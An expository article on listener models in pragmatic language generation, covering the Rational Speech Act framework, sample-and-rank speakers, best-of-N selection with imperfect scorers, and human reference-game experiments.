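# Listener models in pragmatic language generation: how they rank utterances, how they are learned and how they are checked

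## Choosing words by predicting how a listener will understand them

A listener model is the part of a language generator that predicts how a listener will interpret an utterance. The generator takes several possible utterances, uses the model to predict how a listener would interpret each, and outputs the one most likely to convey the intended meaning. Researchers have built such generators to describe objects, caption pictures and issue alerts, and a mathematical account of how people talk is based on the same idea.

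A speaker needs a model of the listener because a true description can still fail to identify the intended object. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Generating Spatial Descriptions*, Golland, Liang and Klein (2010) imagine a speaker who wants to direct a listener to a vase on a table, where both the vase and the table are to the right of another object. "To the right of that object" is true of both, so a listener who relies on the literal meaning has an even chance of guessing wrong. "On the table" is true only of the vase. A speaker who picks at random between these two true phrases succeeds three times in four on average, while one who predicts how the listener will interpret each phrase says "on the table" and succeeds every time.

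This set-up is a reference game. The speaker and listener see the same objects, but only the speaker is told which one is the target. The speaker describes the target, the listener picks an object, and both win if the listener picks the target. The speaker uses a listener model to predict the pick, while the person who makes it is called the real listener. The model's prediction can differ from the real listener's pick, so the utterance the model ranks first may not be the one people understand best.

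### Pragmatics, cooperation and theory of mind

Philosophers and linguists study such choices in the field of pragmatics. Semantics deals with what expressions mean by convention, while pragmatics deals with what a particular speaker conveys by using them on a particular occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* (2006) gives the example of someone who is invited to lunch and answers that they have a one o'clock class they are not prepared for. The speaker never says no, but the other person understands that the answer is no.

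Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, offered an explanation of how listeners get from the words to the message. He treated conversation as a joint activity in which each participant expects the others to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at that point. He called this the cooperative principle and spelled it out in maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (quantity), should not say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for (quality), should be relevant (relation) and should be clear (manner). The phrase "to the right of that object" breaks one of the maxims of manner, "Avoid ambiguity". Grice thought such expectations applied well beyond talk. For example, a person mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. He also conceded that he had framed the maxims too narrowly, as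 if people talked only to exchange information, when they also talk to influence what others do.

To follow these maxims, a speaker needs some idea of what the listener knows and will infer. Psychologists call the ability to form such an idea "theory of mind". Premack and Woodruff (1978), who studied whether chimpanzees have it, defined it as attributing mental states, such as purposes and beliefs, to oneself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe these states directly and because attributing them helps predict behaviour.

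Many papers on language generation, including Nguyen's *Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers* (2023), call the listener model a "theory-of-mind listener". The name is slightly too strong, because a program does not need to represent a person's beliefs to predict which of two pictures they will choose after reading a caption.

### The Rational Speech Act model

Grice's maxims are informal and give no rule for weighing brevity against clarity. The Rational Speech Act (RSA) framework restates them in terms of probability. In *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (2016), Goodman and Frank describe the speaker's utility as a single quantity that replaces the list of maxims. Frank and Goodman published the first version of RSA in 2012, along with data on human judgements that the model fitted closely.

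The basic model has three layers, each defined in terms of the one beneath it. The formulas here follow Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, with small changes of notation. At the bottom is a literal listener, $L_0$:

$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\cdot T(u,s)$$

Here $s$ is a state of the world (in a reference game, which object is the target), $u$ is an utterance, and $P(s)$ is the probability the listener assigns to $s$ before hearing anything. $T(u,s)$ is 1 if $u$ is true of $s$ and 0 if it is false. The sign $\propto$ means that the values on the right must be rescaled to add up to one. The literal listener rules out every object that the utterance does not fit and divides the probability among the rest.

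Above it sits the pragmatic speaker, $S_1$, who wants to convey $s$:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_{L_0}(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

The expression in square brackets is the utility of the utterance. Its first term rises with the probability that the literal listener infers the right state. The second term, $C(u)$, is the cost of the utterance. Goodman and Frank mention the number of words or their frequency as possible measures of it. The rationality parameter $\alpha$ controls how strongly utility determines the speaker's choice. When $\alpha$ is close to zero, the speaker chooses almost at random among all true utterances. As $\alpha$ grows, the choice converges on the utterance with the highest utility.

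The top layer is a pragmatic listener, $L_1$, who applies Bayes' rule to the speaker:

$$P_{L_1}(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\cdot P_{S_1}(u \mid s)$$

This listener considers how likely each state was before the speaker said anything, and how likely the speaker would have been to choose these words if that state were true.

Scontras and colleagues work through a small example with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker may say one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". All objects are equally likely targets, every word has an utterance cost of 0, and $\alpha$ is 1. On hearing "blue", the literal listener assigns probability 1/2 each to the blue square and the blue circle. On hearing "square", it assigns 1/2 to each of the two squares. "Green" and "circle" each fit only one object, which gets probability 1.

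Suppose the speaker means the blue circle. "Green" and "square" are false of it and drop out. "Circle" leads the literal listener to the target with probability 1 and "blue" with probability 1/2. With $\alpha$ at 1 and no costs, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so the speaker chooses words in proportion to those two numbers. Dividing each by their sum, 1.5, gives 2/3 for "circle" and 1/3 for "blue". The same steps for the other targets complete the speaker's probabilities:

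| Target | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

When a pragmatic listener hears "blue", it takes the values in that word's column, 1/2 for the blue square and 1/3 for the blue circle, and rescales them to add up to one, which gives 0.6 and 0.4. The word is equally true of both objects, but the listener favours the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

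If $\alpha$ is 4, a speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" about 94% of the time, and a pragmatic listener who hears "blue" assigns the blue square a probability of 0.89. If "circle" costs $\log 2$ (about 0.69) more than "blue", the extra cost exactly cancels its advantage, and the speaker is equally likely to say either word. With $\alpha$ back at 1 and no costs, a pragmatic listener who hears "blue" will still favour the blue circle if their prior makes it more than 1.5 times as likely as the blue square.

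The connection to Grice is fairly direct. With equal priors, and for an utterance that is true of the target and fits $n(u)$ objects in all, the speaker's rule reduces to

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto \left(\frac{1}{n(u)}\right)^{\alpha} e^{-\alpha C(u)}$$

and false utterances get probability zero. Scontras and colleagues match the ban on falsehood to the maxim of quality, the preference for words that fit few objects to quantity, and the preference for cheap words to manner.

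A language generator needs only the lower two layers, a listener model and a speaker that uses it. Most research has focused on the third layer, the pragmatic listener, which is used to explain how people understand utterances. Goodman and Frank noted in 2016 that most RSA work after the first studies modelled listeners' judgements rather than speakers' choices of words. The stack can also have more than three layers. A speaker can model a pragmatic listener instead of a literal one, and *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) considers pairs of speakers and listeners who reason to different depths.

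### Sampling and ranking in place of enumeration

To turn the proportionality in the speaker's rule into probabilities, a program must sum over every utterance the speaker could produce. This is trivial with four words. It was still manageable for Golland and colleagues, whose program combined ten prepositions with the objects in a room, 22 on average. That makes about 210 phrases such as "on the table", and the program could compute the listener's response to each of them, and to longer phrases up to a fixed limit. Open-ended language allows too many utterances for this. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words yields $10^{30}$ ten-word strings. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but a program needs a way to avoid them.

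*Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (Andreas and Klein, 2016) explains why standard efficient search does not help. Such methods build the best sentence from smaller pieces, which requires a score that breaks down into contributions from individual words. Andreas and Klein's listener model assigns one probability to a whole description, so an unfinished sentence has no score.

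They brought in a second model instead, a base speaker. This is an ordinary captioning network that sees the target picture alone and produces plausible descriptions of it, with no regard to the other picture (the distractor) from which the listener must tell it apart. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Draw a number of descriptions from the base speaker. These form the candidate set.
2. For each candidate, compute the probability that the listener model, given both pictures, picks the target.
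3. Output the candidate with the highest probability.

In one of their examples, the target picture shows an owl that wears a hat and sits in a tree. A captioning network might produce a true sentence about either the hat or the tree, but only the tree sentence lets a person reliably find the right picture, because the distractor has no tree. A good listener model would score the hat sentence near one half and the tree sentence near one, and so rank the tree sentence first. The base speaker and the listener model together make up a pragmatic speaker, which can only output sentences that the base speaker proposed. If all of those are ambiguous, its output will be too.

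The procedure looks like a shortcut, but it stays close to the RSA formula. *An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics* (2018) treats the cost of an utterance as a language model, so that sentences nobody would write become expensive. If $C(u)$ is the negative logarithm of the base speaker's probability for $u$, and $\alpha$ is 1, the speaker's rule becomes

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto P_{S_0}(u \mid s)\cdot P_{L_0}(s \mid u)$$

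where $S_0$ is the base speaker. Nguyen starts from the same product in defining a "bounded pragmatic speaker", one with limited computing power and an imperfect listener model, and shows that sampling and ranking approximates the utterance for which the product is highest. The base speaker's probabilities determine which sentences get into the candidate set, and the listener model decides among those.

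Once a sentence is in the set, however, the three steps take no account of how odd it is. A freak candidate wins if it happens to score best. Andreas and Klein saw a danger here, since a learned listener model has flaws, and a search for whatever it scores highest may turn up sentences that get exactly the right response from the model while no longer resembling human language. They therefore let the base speaker take part in the scoring as well. For a description $d$ of the target $t$ the score is

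$$P_{S_0}(d \mid t)^{\lambda}\cdot P_{L_0}(t \mid d)^{1-\lambda}$$

The weight $\lambda$ ranges from 0, where only the listener model counts, to 1, where only the base speaker does. People playing the game picked the right picture more often with the resulting descriptions than with those of the base speaker alone.

### From spatial phrases to large language models

Golland and colleagues built a speaker model that used a learned listener model to choose phrases, and they tested it on people. The listener model was log-linear, meaning that it added up weighted features of the scene, such as the distance between two objects or whether one contains the other, and turned the totals into probabilities. The researchers trained it on phrases that people had chosen to describe objects in three-dimensional models of rooms. They used the same data to train a direct speaker, which chose phrases without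 a listener model. Human listeners found the target 53% of the time with phrases from the speaker that used a listener model, 38% with the direct speaker's phrases and 41% with phrases chosen by other people. All these figures are low partly because a single phrase such as "on the table" often cannot single out one object in a crowded room.

Longer phrases are more precise but harder to follow, and a listener model that ignores this difficulty will always favour them. Golland and colleagues therefore included distraction in theirs. For each relation in a phrase, the simulated listener has some probability of losing focus, in which case it guesses at random. A longer phrase then ranks higher only if the added precision outweighs the added risk of distraction. This plays the same role as the cost term in RSA, but it represents the listener's limits rather than the speaker's effort.

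Programs of the next few years mostly kept to small domains. *Colors in Context* (2017) reviews them, including a speaker for reference games that Monroe and Potts trained end to end in 2015, and observes that many of these models still had to list every possible utterance. Andreas and Klein needed neither the list nor the hand-written grammar. A speaker that learns by imitation needs examples of people describing things to tell them apart, and such examples are scarce. Andreas and Klein's two networks needed only ordinary captions, each written for a single picture. To train the listener model, they paired each captioned picture with a random one and adjusted the network until it matched the caption to the right picture. *Colors in Context* then applied the same techniques to understanding, in a program that identifies the colour a person is describing.

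Large language models can now both propose utterances and predict how a listener will understand them, without any training for the task. In *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), the speaker has to give a clue to a position on a scale. A language model proposes 32 clues, and a language model prompted to act as the listener reweights them by how likely each is to lead to the right position. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes a system that also generates utterances with a language model and evaluates them in separate calls. *(RSA)^2* (2025), which interprets figurative language rather than producing it, uses a language model to supply 50 things the speaker might have said instead.

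These methods all choose one utterance at a time. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) covers a series of alerts to a person in a changing situation. Its planner models what the listener believes, updates that model as events unfold, and decides which alerts to give, and how specific to make them, within a fixed budget for speaking.

### What a listener model can learn from

The quality of the ranking depends on where the listener model comes from. The main sources are these:

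- Human-written descriptions: the model learns to recover the object or picture that a person was describing.
- A partner's observed choices: the speaker adjusts the model to one particular listener after seeing what that listener picks, as in the partner-adaptation extensions of RSA that *TRACE* (2026) mentions.
- Behaviour such as gaze: where people look after hearing a description is a clue to what they took it to mean.
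- Human ratings: a model trained to predict how people rate an utterance also predicts a listener's response, and Nguyen counts the reward models used to train chatbots as listener models for this reason.
- A prompted language model: it gets the utterance and a request to interpret it, and its answer, or the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, serves as the prediction.

Some kinds of training data are much closer than others to what a listener model has to predict. Descriptions record what speakers said, not what listeners did on hearing it. Golland and colleagues trained their listener model on descriptions by treating the speaker's target as the object that a listener would have guessed. That is reasonable if people's descriptions usually lead listeners to the target, but in their own test, listeners who heard phrases chosen by other people missed the target more often than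 they found it.

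## The conditions under which a listener model ranks candidates correctly

A pragmatic speaker may fail to choose the best utterance because the base speaker never proposes it or because the listener model ranks another one higher. *Define, Evaluate, and Improve Task-Oriented Cognitive Capabilities for Instruction Generation Models* (Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé, 2023) separates these two failures using a model called the bounded pragmatic speaker. The paper applies this model to directions for walking through buildings, and Nguyen extended it to language models in general.

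For a given meaning that the speaker wants to convey, three numbers describe each utterance $u$:

- $b(u)$ is the probability that the base speaker produces it.
- $m(u)$ is the listener model's estimate of the probability that the listener recovers the intended meaning.
- $r(u)$ is the probability that the real listener does.

The ideal output is the utterance with the highest $r$. Nguyen's unbounded speaker has a perfect copy of the listener and enough computing power to try every possible utterance, so it could find this one. The bounded speaker instead draws $N$ candidates from the base speaker and outputs the one with the highest $m$, which approximates choosing the utterance with the highest product $b(u)\cdot m(u)$.

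The shortcut is reasonable only for moderate $N$, because with enough draws the base speaker's probabilities no longer affect the outcome. Suppose a plain sentence has $b = 0.3$ and $m = 0.8$, while an odd one has $b = 0.001$ and $m = 0.95$. The product is 0.24 for the plain sentence and about 0.001 for the odd one, so it ranks the plain sentence first. The shortcut ranks the odd sentence above the plain one whenever the odd one is drawn, which happens 1% of the time with ten draws and 63% of the time with 1,000.

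A less greedy choice avoids this. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a rule that picks a candidate at random, giving higher-scoring candidates a higher probability. If the probabilities are proportional to $m$, the speaker's outputs approach the distribution given by the product, and the KL divergence between the two distributions (a standard measure of how far they differ) shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. However, the speaker sometimes outputs a candidate that its listener model ranks low.

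### Two conditions and a third cause of failure

According to Zhao and colleagues, the bounded speaker outputs the best utterance, $u^*$, only if the candidate set contains $u^*$ and the listener model ranks it first among the candidates. They call the ability to meet the first condition search capability and the ability to meet the second pragmatic capability.

The chance of meeting the first condition is $1-(1-b(u^*))^N$. If the base speaker produces the best utterance 5% of the time, a set of 10 contains it with probability 40% and a set of 50 with probability 92%. Most sentences of any length are far rarer than that, so in open-ended language the condition usually fails. This matters less than it might seem, because many paraphrases work nearly as well as the best one. If $u_c$ is the best candidate in the set and $\hat u$ the one the speaker picks, the total loss splits into two parts:

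$$r(u^*)-r(\hat u)=\big[r(u^*)-r(u_c)\big]+\big[r(u_c)-r(\hat u)\big]$$

The first bracket is the loss from search, and the second is the loss from ranking. Adding candidates can only reduce the search loss, but it can increase the ranking loss.

Nguyen adds a third cause of failure, a slow or faulty inference algorithm. Even with a perfect base speaker and a perfect listener model, the procedure that combines them may not find the best utterance in a reasonable time. In a speaker that works by sampling, this cause is hard to separate from a weak base speaker, because drawing more samples compensates for a low $b(u^*)$. Part of the difficulty of finding the best utterance is fundamental. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, point out that finding a language model's single most probable output is NP-hard in the worst case (nobody knows an efficient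 method that works for every model), although computing the probability of a given output is easy.

### Correct order and correct probabilities

The second condition concerns only the order of the scores. Suppose that real listeners understand three candidates 80%, 70% and 40% of the time, and that two listener models score them as follows:

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Average error |
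|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | |
| Model A | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Model B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

Model A greatly underestimates every candidate's chance of success, but a speaker using it still chooses the best one. Model B is much more accurate, yet a speaker using it chooses candidate 2, which lowers the success rate by ten percentage points. Changing the scores without changing their order does not affect the speaker's choice.

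Accurate scores still limit how much worse the chosen candidate can be than the best one in the set. If every score is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the difference is at most $2\varepsilon$, because the model can overrate the chosen candidate by at most $\varepsilon$ and underrate the best one by at most $\varepsilon$. Model B's largest error is 0.06, so the candidate it wrongly chose could be at most 0.12 worse than the best. But this guarantee requires a limit on every error, and a model with a small average error may still be badly wrong about a few utterances.

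Measuring errors in order would suit the task better than measuring the size of errors. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, draw two outputs at random from the base model and count how often the scorer ranks them in the wrong order. Model A gets all three pairs in the table right, and model B gets one wrong. But every wrong pair counts equally, even though confusing candidate 1 with candidate 2 loses 0.10 and confusing it with candidate 3 loses 0.40. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee good results on average.

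The probabilities themselves matter when a speaker uses them for more than ranking. A program that speaks only if the listener is at least 60% likely to understand would stay silent if it used model A, even though candidate 1 succeeds 80% of the time.

### Why more candidates can hurt

Language model researchers call the sampling and ranking procedure best-of-$N$ selection. They usually score candidates with a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, but the problem of ranking with an imperfect predictor is the same.

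Suppose a listener model overrates 2% of the base speaker's utterances so much that they score higher than any sound one. The probability that a set of 10 candidates contains at least one of them is $1-0.98^{10}$, or 18%. For a set of 100 it is 87%. The speaker picks an overrated utterance whenever the set contains one, so it chooses wrongly in most sets of 100 even though the model scores 98% of utterances correctly.

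Meanwhile, the benefit of extra candidates levels off. Suppose people understand the overrated utterances 20% of the time, the success rates of the sound ones are spread evenly between 40% and 90%, and the model ranks the sound ones perfectly. The expected success rate is then 64% with one candidate, peaks at 76% with five, and falls to 73% with ten and 29% with 100.

Experiments show the same rise and fall. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model generate up to 512 answers to each question, used a reward model to pick one, and checked it against the correct answer. On grade-school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On a more varied set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Yu and colleagues explain that a larger set of candidates contains more answers unlike those the reward model learned from,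 and that some of these score well because of superficial features such as formatting.

Results can start to get worse at a small number of candidates. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Dubois and colleagues in which results got worse beyond 16 candidates when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, about the rate at which human raters disagree. In the paper's own test with little training data for the reward model, results declined beyond 32 candidates.

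One remedy is to lower the scores of atypical candidates. Yu and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. If the second network reproduces them poorly for a given answer, that answer is probably atypical, so they subtract a penalty from its score. With 512 candidates, this raised accuracy to 81.1% on the maths problems and to 11.0% on the varied tasks. On the varied tasks, however, ignoring the reward model's score and picking the answer with the smallest penalty did better still, at 22.1%.

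### What the theory of best-of-N guarantees

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved how the gains and losses from more candidates trade off. Their theory starts from two quantities, given here in terms of a listener model. One is the model's mean squared error over utterances drawn from the base speaker:

$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim b}\big[(m(u)-r(u))^2\big]$$

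The other is coverage, which compares the base speaker $b$ with some better speaker $\pi$. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the average of $\pi(u)/b(u)$ over the utterances the better speaker produces, and it is large when the base speaker rarely produces them. If the better speaker always says $u^*$, then $C$ is $1/b(u^*)$, so a sentence that the base speaker produces 5% of the time gives a $C$ of 20.

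For that simple comparison, and once $N$ is at least $1/b(u^*)$, their result gives

$$r(u^*)-\mathbb{E}[r(\hat u)]\;\lesssim\; e^{-N\,b(u^*)}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\lesssim$ means that the formula leaves out constant factors. The first term is roughly the chance that the set lacks the best utterance, and it shrinks quickly. The second is the cost of ranking errors. Picking from $N$ candidates makes any utterance at most $N$ times as likely as it was under the base speaker, so it multiplies the mean squared error by at most $N$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the second term is 0.1 for 4 candidates and 0.5 for 100. At 400 it reaches 1, and the guarantee is empty.

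A better speaker may also spread its choices over many good utterances, some of which the base speaker rarely proposes. The first term then falls only about as fast as $C/N$. Even with the best choice of $N$, the upper bound on the loss is of the order of $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, and Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-$N$ does no better. No method can guarantee a loss below the order of $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/2}$. If $C\varepsilon^2$ is 0.001, these two expressions are about 0.10 and 0.03.

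Huang and colleagues also give a method that reaches this limit. It discards candidates that score below a threshold and picks at random among the rest, with probability proportional to how far each score exceeds the threshold. Its guarantee does not weaken as $N$ grows, but someone has to choose how cautious to make it. In a test on grade-school maths with 8,192 candidates, it did better than best-of-$N$ when the reward model was poor. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-$N$ made accuracy 5.6% worse than the base model's, while the cautious method improved it by 0.9%. With the largest, both methods improved it by 12 to 13%.

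Sriraman and Block argue that average reward is an artificial measure when people only ever compare pairs of answers, and that it makes more sense to measure how often the chosen answer beats a random one from the base model. By that measure, best-of-$N$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, provided that the pairwise error is small and $N$ is well chosen. Too many candidates still make the results worse, so Sriraman and Block propose picking at random from a fixed top fraction, such as the best 100 out of 1,000, instead of taking the top candidate. Adding more candidates then no longer makes the selection more extreme.

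The measure that Huang and colleagues use seems more natural for a listener model. An experimenter can count the share of people who pick the right object, and a speaker who narrowly wins most comparisons but occasionally confuses everyone is not a good speaker.

### Scoring by the listener model alone or by the product

How well the weighted score of Andreas and Klein, $b(u)^{\lambda}\cdot m(u)^{1-\lambda}$, guards against freak candidates depends on the weight, as three invented candidates show:

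| Candidate | $b$ | $m$ | Score at $\lambda=0$ | Score at $\lambda=0.2$ | Score at $\lambda=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Vague | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Garbled | 0.00001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.003 |

With the listener model alone ($\lambda = 0$), the garbled sentence ranks first. At $\lambda = 0.5$, which gives the same ranking as the plain product, the vague sentence ranks first because the base speaker produces it five times as often as the clear one. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the clear sentence ranks first.

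A theoretical argument supports keeping the base speaker's probability. In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) apply an earlier theorem to show that doing so amounts to planning for the worst case within a certain range of scoring errors. That range includes large overestimates for utterances the base speaker seldom produces, but only small ones for common utterances. The theorem covers a speaker that samples its output from a distribution like the product, so it supports ranking by the product only indirectly.

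In practice, however, Jinnai and colleagues found that adding the base model's log-probability to the reward score did not improve on best-of-$N$ in most cases. One reason is that the log-probability of a long text varies widely. For 128 replies to a single question about actors, the penalty ranged from 627 to 5,870. This problem should be milder for one-sentence descriptions. Another reason is that log-probability treats "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." as entirely different outputs. A bonus for similarity in meaning to the other candidates in the set worked better. Huang and colleagues also note that, in theory, sampling from a distribution of this product form can fall short of the best possible guarantee, whatever the weight.

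The product also makes the size of the listener's scores matter again. Suppose the base speaker's probabilities for candidates 1 and 2 in the earlier table are 0.200 and 0.225. With the true success rates, the product is higher for candidate 1 (0.160 against 0.158). With model A's scores, it is higher for candidate 2 (0.113 against 0.110), even though those scores rank the two candidates correctly.

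### Distribution shift, calibration and differences between listeners

The theorems on best-of-$N$ assume that the scorer is accurate on the base speaker's own utterances. A listener model trained on human descriptions may not be. Zhao and colleagues point out that machine-generated instructions can be wrong, ungrammatical, or different in style from anything in the training data. Selection shifts the distribution further, because the top-ranked candidates are not typical even of the base speaker. A listener model may therefore do well on a test set of human sentences, less well on random machine sentences, and worst on the machine sentences it ranks first.

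Good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for ranking candidates correctly. Model A is badly calibrated but ranks perfectly. Over many sets like the one in the table, a model that gave every candidate the average success rate of 0.63 would be right about as often as its scores imply, but it would have no basis for choosing among them. Poor calibration harms the ranking when it is uneven, for example when a model is overconfident about strange sentences but not about ordinary ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore use ensembles to get listener models whose uncertainty remains calibrated on unfamiliar instructions.

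Because listeners differ, a model with no error on average can still rank candidates wrongly for some of them. For example, locals might understand "by the old mill" 95% of the time and visitors 30%, while both groups understand "second left after the bridge" 75% of the time. If 60% of listeners are locals, the mill directions succeed 69% of the time overall, so the bridge directions are better. If 80% are locals, the mill directions succeed 82% of the time and are better. In either case, a model that predicts the averages exactly ranks the less reliable directions first for one of the two groups, unless it has information about who is listening. Zhao and colleagues had only one person follow each instruction, so they could not measure how much interpretations of the same instruction vary.

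### Small differences between speaker and listener

No listener model matches a real listener exactly, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* that small mismatches have small effects for a certain kind of speaker and listener. Both start from a table of how well each utterance fits each meaning, together with prior probabilities for the utterances and the meanings. Each then alternately rescales the table's rows and columns until the values converge, which corresponds to reasoning about the other without end, whereas RSA stops after one or two steps.

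If two agents' tables and priors differ slightly, their plans for speaking and interpreting also differ only slightly. When every entry in the table is positive, the plans also change smoothly, so a speaker who discovers a mismatch can estimate the corrected plan without starting over. Wang and colleagues ran simulations with 100 utterances and 100 meanings in which they altered 3% of the entries in one agent's table. This harmed communication more when the agents ended after one step than when they continued until the numbers stopped changing.

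These results do not extend to a speaker who always takes the top-ranked utterance. The theory includes a greediness parameter, which works much like $\alpha$ in RSA. As it grows, each agent's plan usually approaches a rigid code with one utterance per meaning, and if the two agents' tables lead to different codes, the agents become completely mismatched. Suppose that in the speaker's table one word fits a circle slightly better than a square (0.51 against 0.49) and a second word does the opposite, while the listener's table has the values for the two shapes swapped. The agents then succeed about half the time at a greediness of 1, which is no better than chance, and fail every time when greediness is very high.

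Errors in the listener model do less harm if the listener's interpretations stay fixed and do not become more extreme along with the speaker's choices. Errors of at most $\varepsilon$ can then only reverse the order of candidates whose true success rates are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, so a wrong choice lowers the success rate by at most $2\varepsilon$. But this argument, like the theorems of Wang and colleagues, assumes that the errors are small for every utterance. It does not cover the 2% of utterances that a listener model badly overrates, which a search for the highest score tends to select.

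### Whether a language model is its own listener

Nguyen also claims that any language model is already a bounded pragmatic speaker, one that serves as its own listener. The argument is to use the model's probability for an utterance twice, once as $b$ and once as the listener's score:

$$\arg\max_u\, b(u)=\arg\max_u\, b(u)\cdot b(u)$$

The identity holds because squaring non-negative numbers doesn't change which of them is largest. It would also hold for any other program that picks the option with the highest score, so it isn't enough by itself to predict which utterances a language model will produce or whether people will understand them.

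It also relies on a loose sense of "listener". A listener that applies Bayes' rule compares the possible meanings. Suppose that, for the owl picture from the previous section, a captioning model gives the hat sentence a probability of 0.5 and the tree sentence 0.4, and that for the distractor it gives them 0.5 and 0. The captioning model alone would choose the hat sentence for the owl. A Bayesian listener built from the same numbers picks the owl with probability 0.5 given the hat sentence and 1 given the tree sentence. Multiplying these by the captioning model's probabilities for the owl gives 0.25 and 0.40, so a speaker with this listener chooses the tree sentence. The identity therefore fails if the listener compares meanings, which is what makes a listener model useful.

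Nguyen concedes that the self-listening speaker is trivial but defends it as a guide to improvement. Viewing a language model as a base speaker and a listener that share one network suggests replacing either part with a specialised one, while viewing it as a single block gives few hints about what to fix. Each cause of failure then suggests a remedy: more training data for the base speaker, a separate scorer for the listener, and better search for the inference algorithm. This defence is reasonable and, unlike the identity, testable. If a person takes over one part and the results improve a lot, that part was the weak one. Zhao and colleagues ran this kind of test.

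Treating existing systems as bounded speakers in that test required an extra assumption, because a real system does not examine every utterance. The assumption was that a system's usual search method finds an output that the system rates as more probable than any of ten random samples. This was true 70% to 90% of the time for the systems studied.

A model's own probabilities can also improve its output. In 2024 work on self-improvement, Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers from a language model and kept the one with the highest probability under that same model. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word at each step. The procedure gives the model no new information, so the gain comes from better search, which addresses Nguyen's third cause of failure. It cannot correct a model's wrong predictions about how people will understand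 a sentence.

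## Experiments on whether human speakers model their listeners

RSA began as an account of how people talk, so psychologists have tested its assumptions on people. Their experiments show which words speakers choose and which quantities predict whether listeners understand. The experiments cannot show whether an engineered listener model ranks sentences correctly, because none of them tested one.

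### The betting experiment

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, recruited 745 people online and showed each of them one set of three objects, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The participants divided a stake of 100 among the possible answers according to how likely each seemed. They worked in three groups:

- Speakers (206 people) imagined that they wanted to refer to one of the objects and bet on which word they would use, for example "blue" or "circle".
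- Listeners (263 people) learned which word someone had used and bet on the object that person meant.
- The salience group (276 people) had the listeners' task, but with a word they did not know. Their bets showed which objects people expect a speaker to talk about, and they supplied the prior $P(s)$.

The researchers set $\alpha$ to 1 and ignored cost, so the model's speaker favoured words that fit few objects. The average bets correlated with the model's predictions at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. Some predictions were trivial, because a listener can choose only one object when the word fits no others. Without the predictions of 0 and 100, the correlation for listeners was 0.87.

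The speakers' bets show that people prefer informative words, but they don't show that people find those words by imagining a listener. Speakers and listeners saw the same objects, so a speaker could find an informative word by counting how many objects each word fits. Also, no one in the experiment acted on the speakers' words.

### How much a literal listener explains

A high correlation is weak evidence for RSA if a simpler model does as well. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) therefore compared RSA with a literal listener, which uses only the word's meaning and the prior, in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*. They noted that in about a third of Frank and Goodman's trials the word fit only one object, and in about 40% reasoning could not settle which object the speaker meant. The two models agree in all these cases. Reasoning about the speaker could single out one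 object in only about 17% of the trials.

The group then ran three experiments of its own, again with one trial per person. The first had 3,374 participants and 24 combinations of scene and word. Listeners' choices correlated at 0.87 with RSA's predictions and at 0.89 with those of the literal listener model. Without the trivial predictions, the correlations were 0.52 for RSA and 0.61 for the literal listener.

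The most informative scenes had the same structure as the blue square, blue circle and green square. In a scene with a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot, for example, a pragmatic listener favours the blue boot on hearing either "blue" or "boot". The table gives the share of listeners who chose the blue boot, as well as two benchmarks calculated by assuming that all three objects are equally likely targets.

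| | Heard "blue" | Heard "boot" |
|---|---|---|
| RSA prediction with $\alpha = 1$ | 60% | 60% |
| Experiment 1 | 49% | 46% |
| Experiment 2 | 64% | 45% |
| Experiment 3 | 61% | 37% |
| Bayesian listener who knows how the speakers in experiment 1 chose | 84% | 87% |

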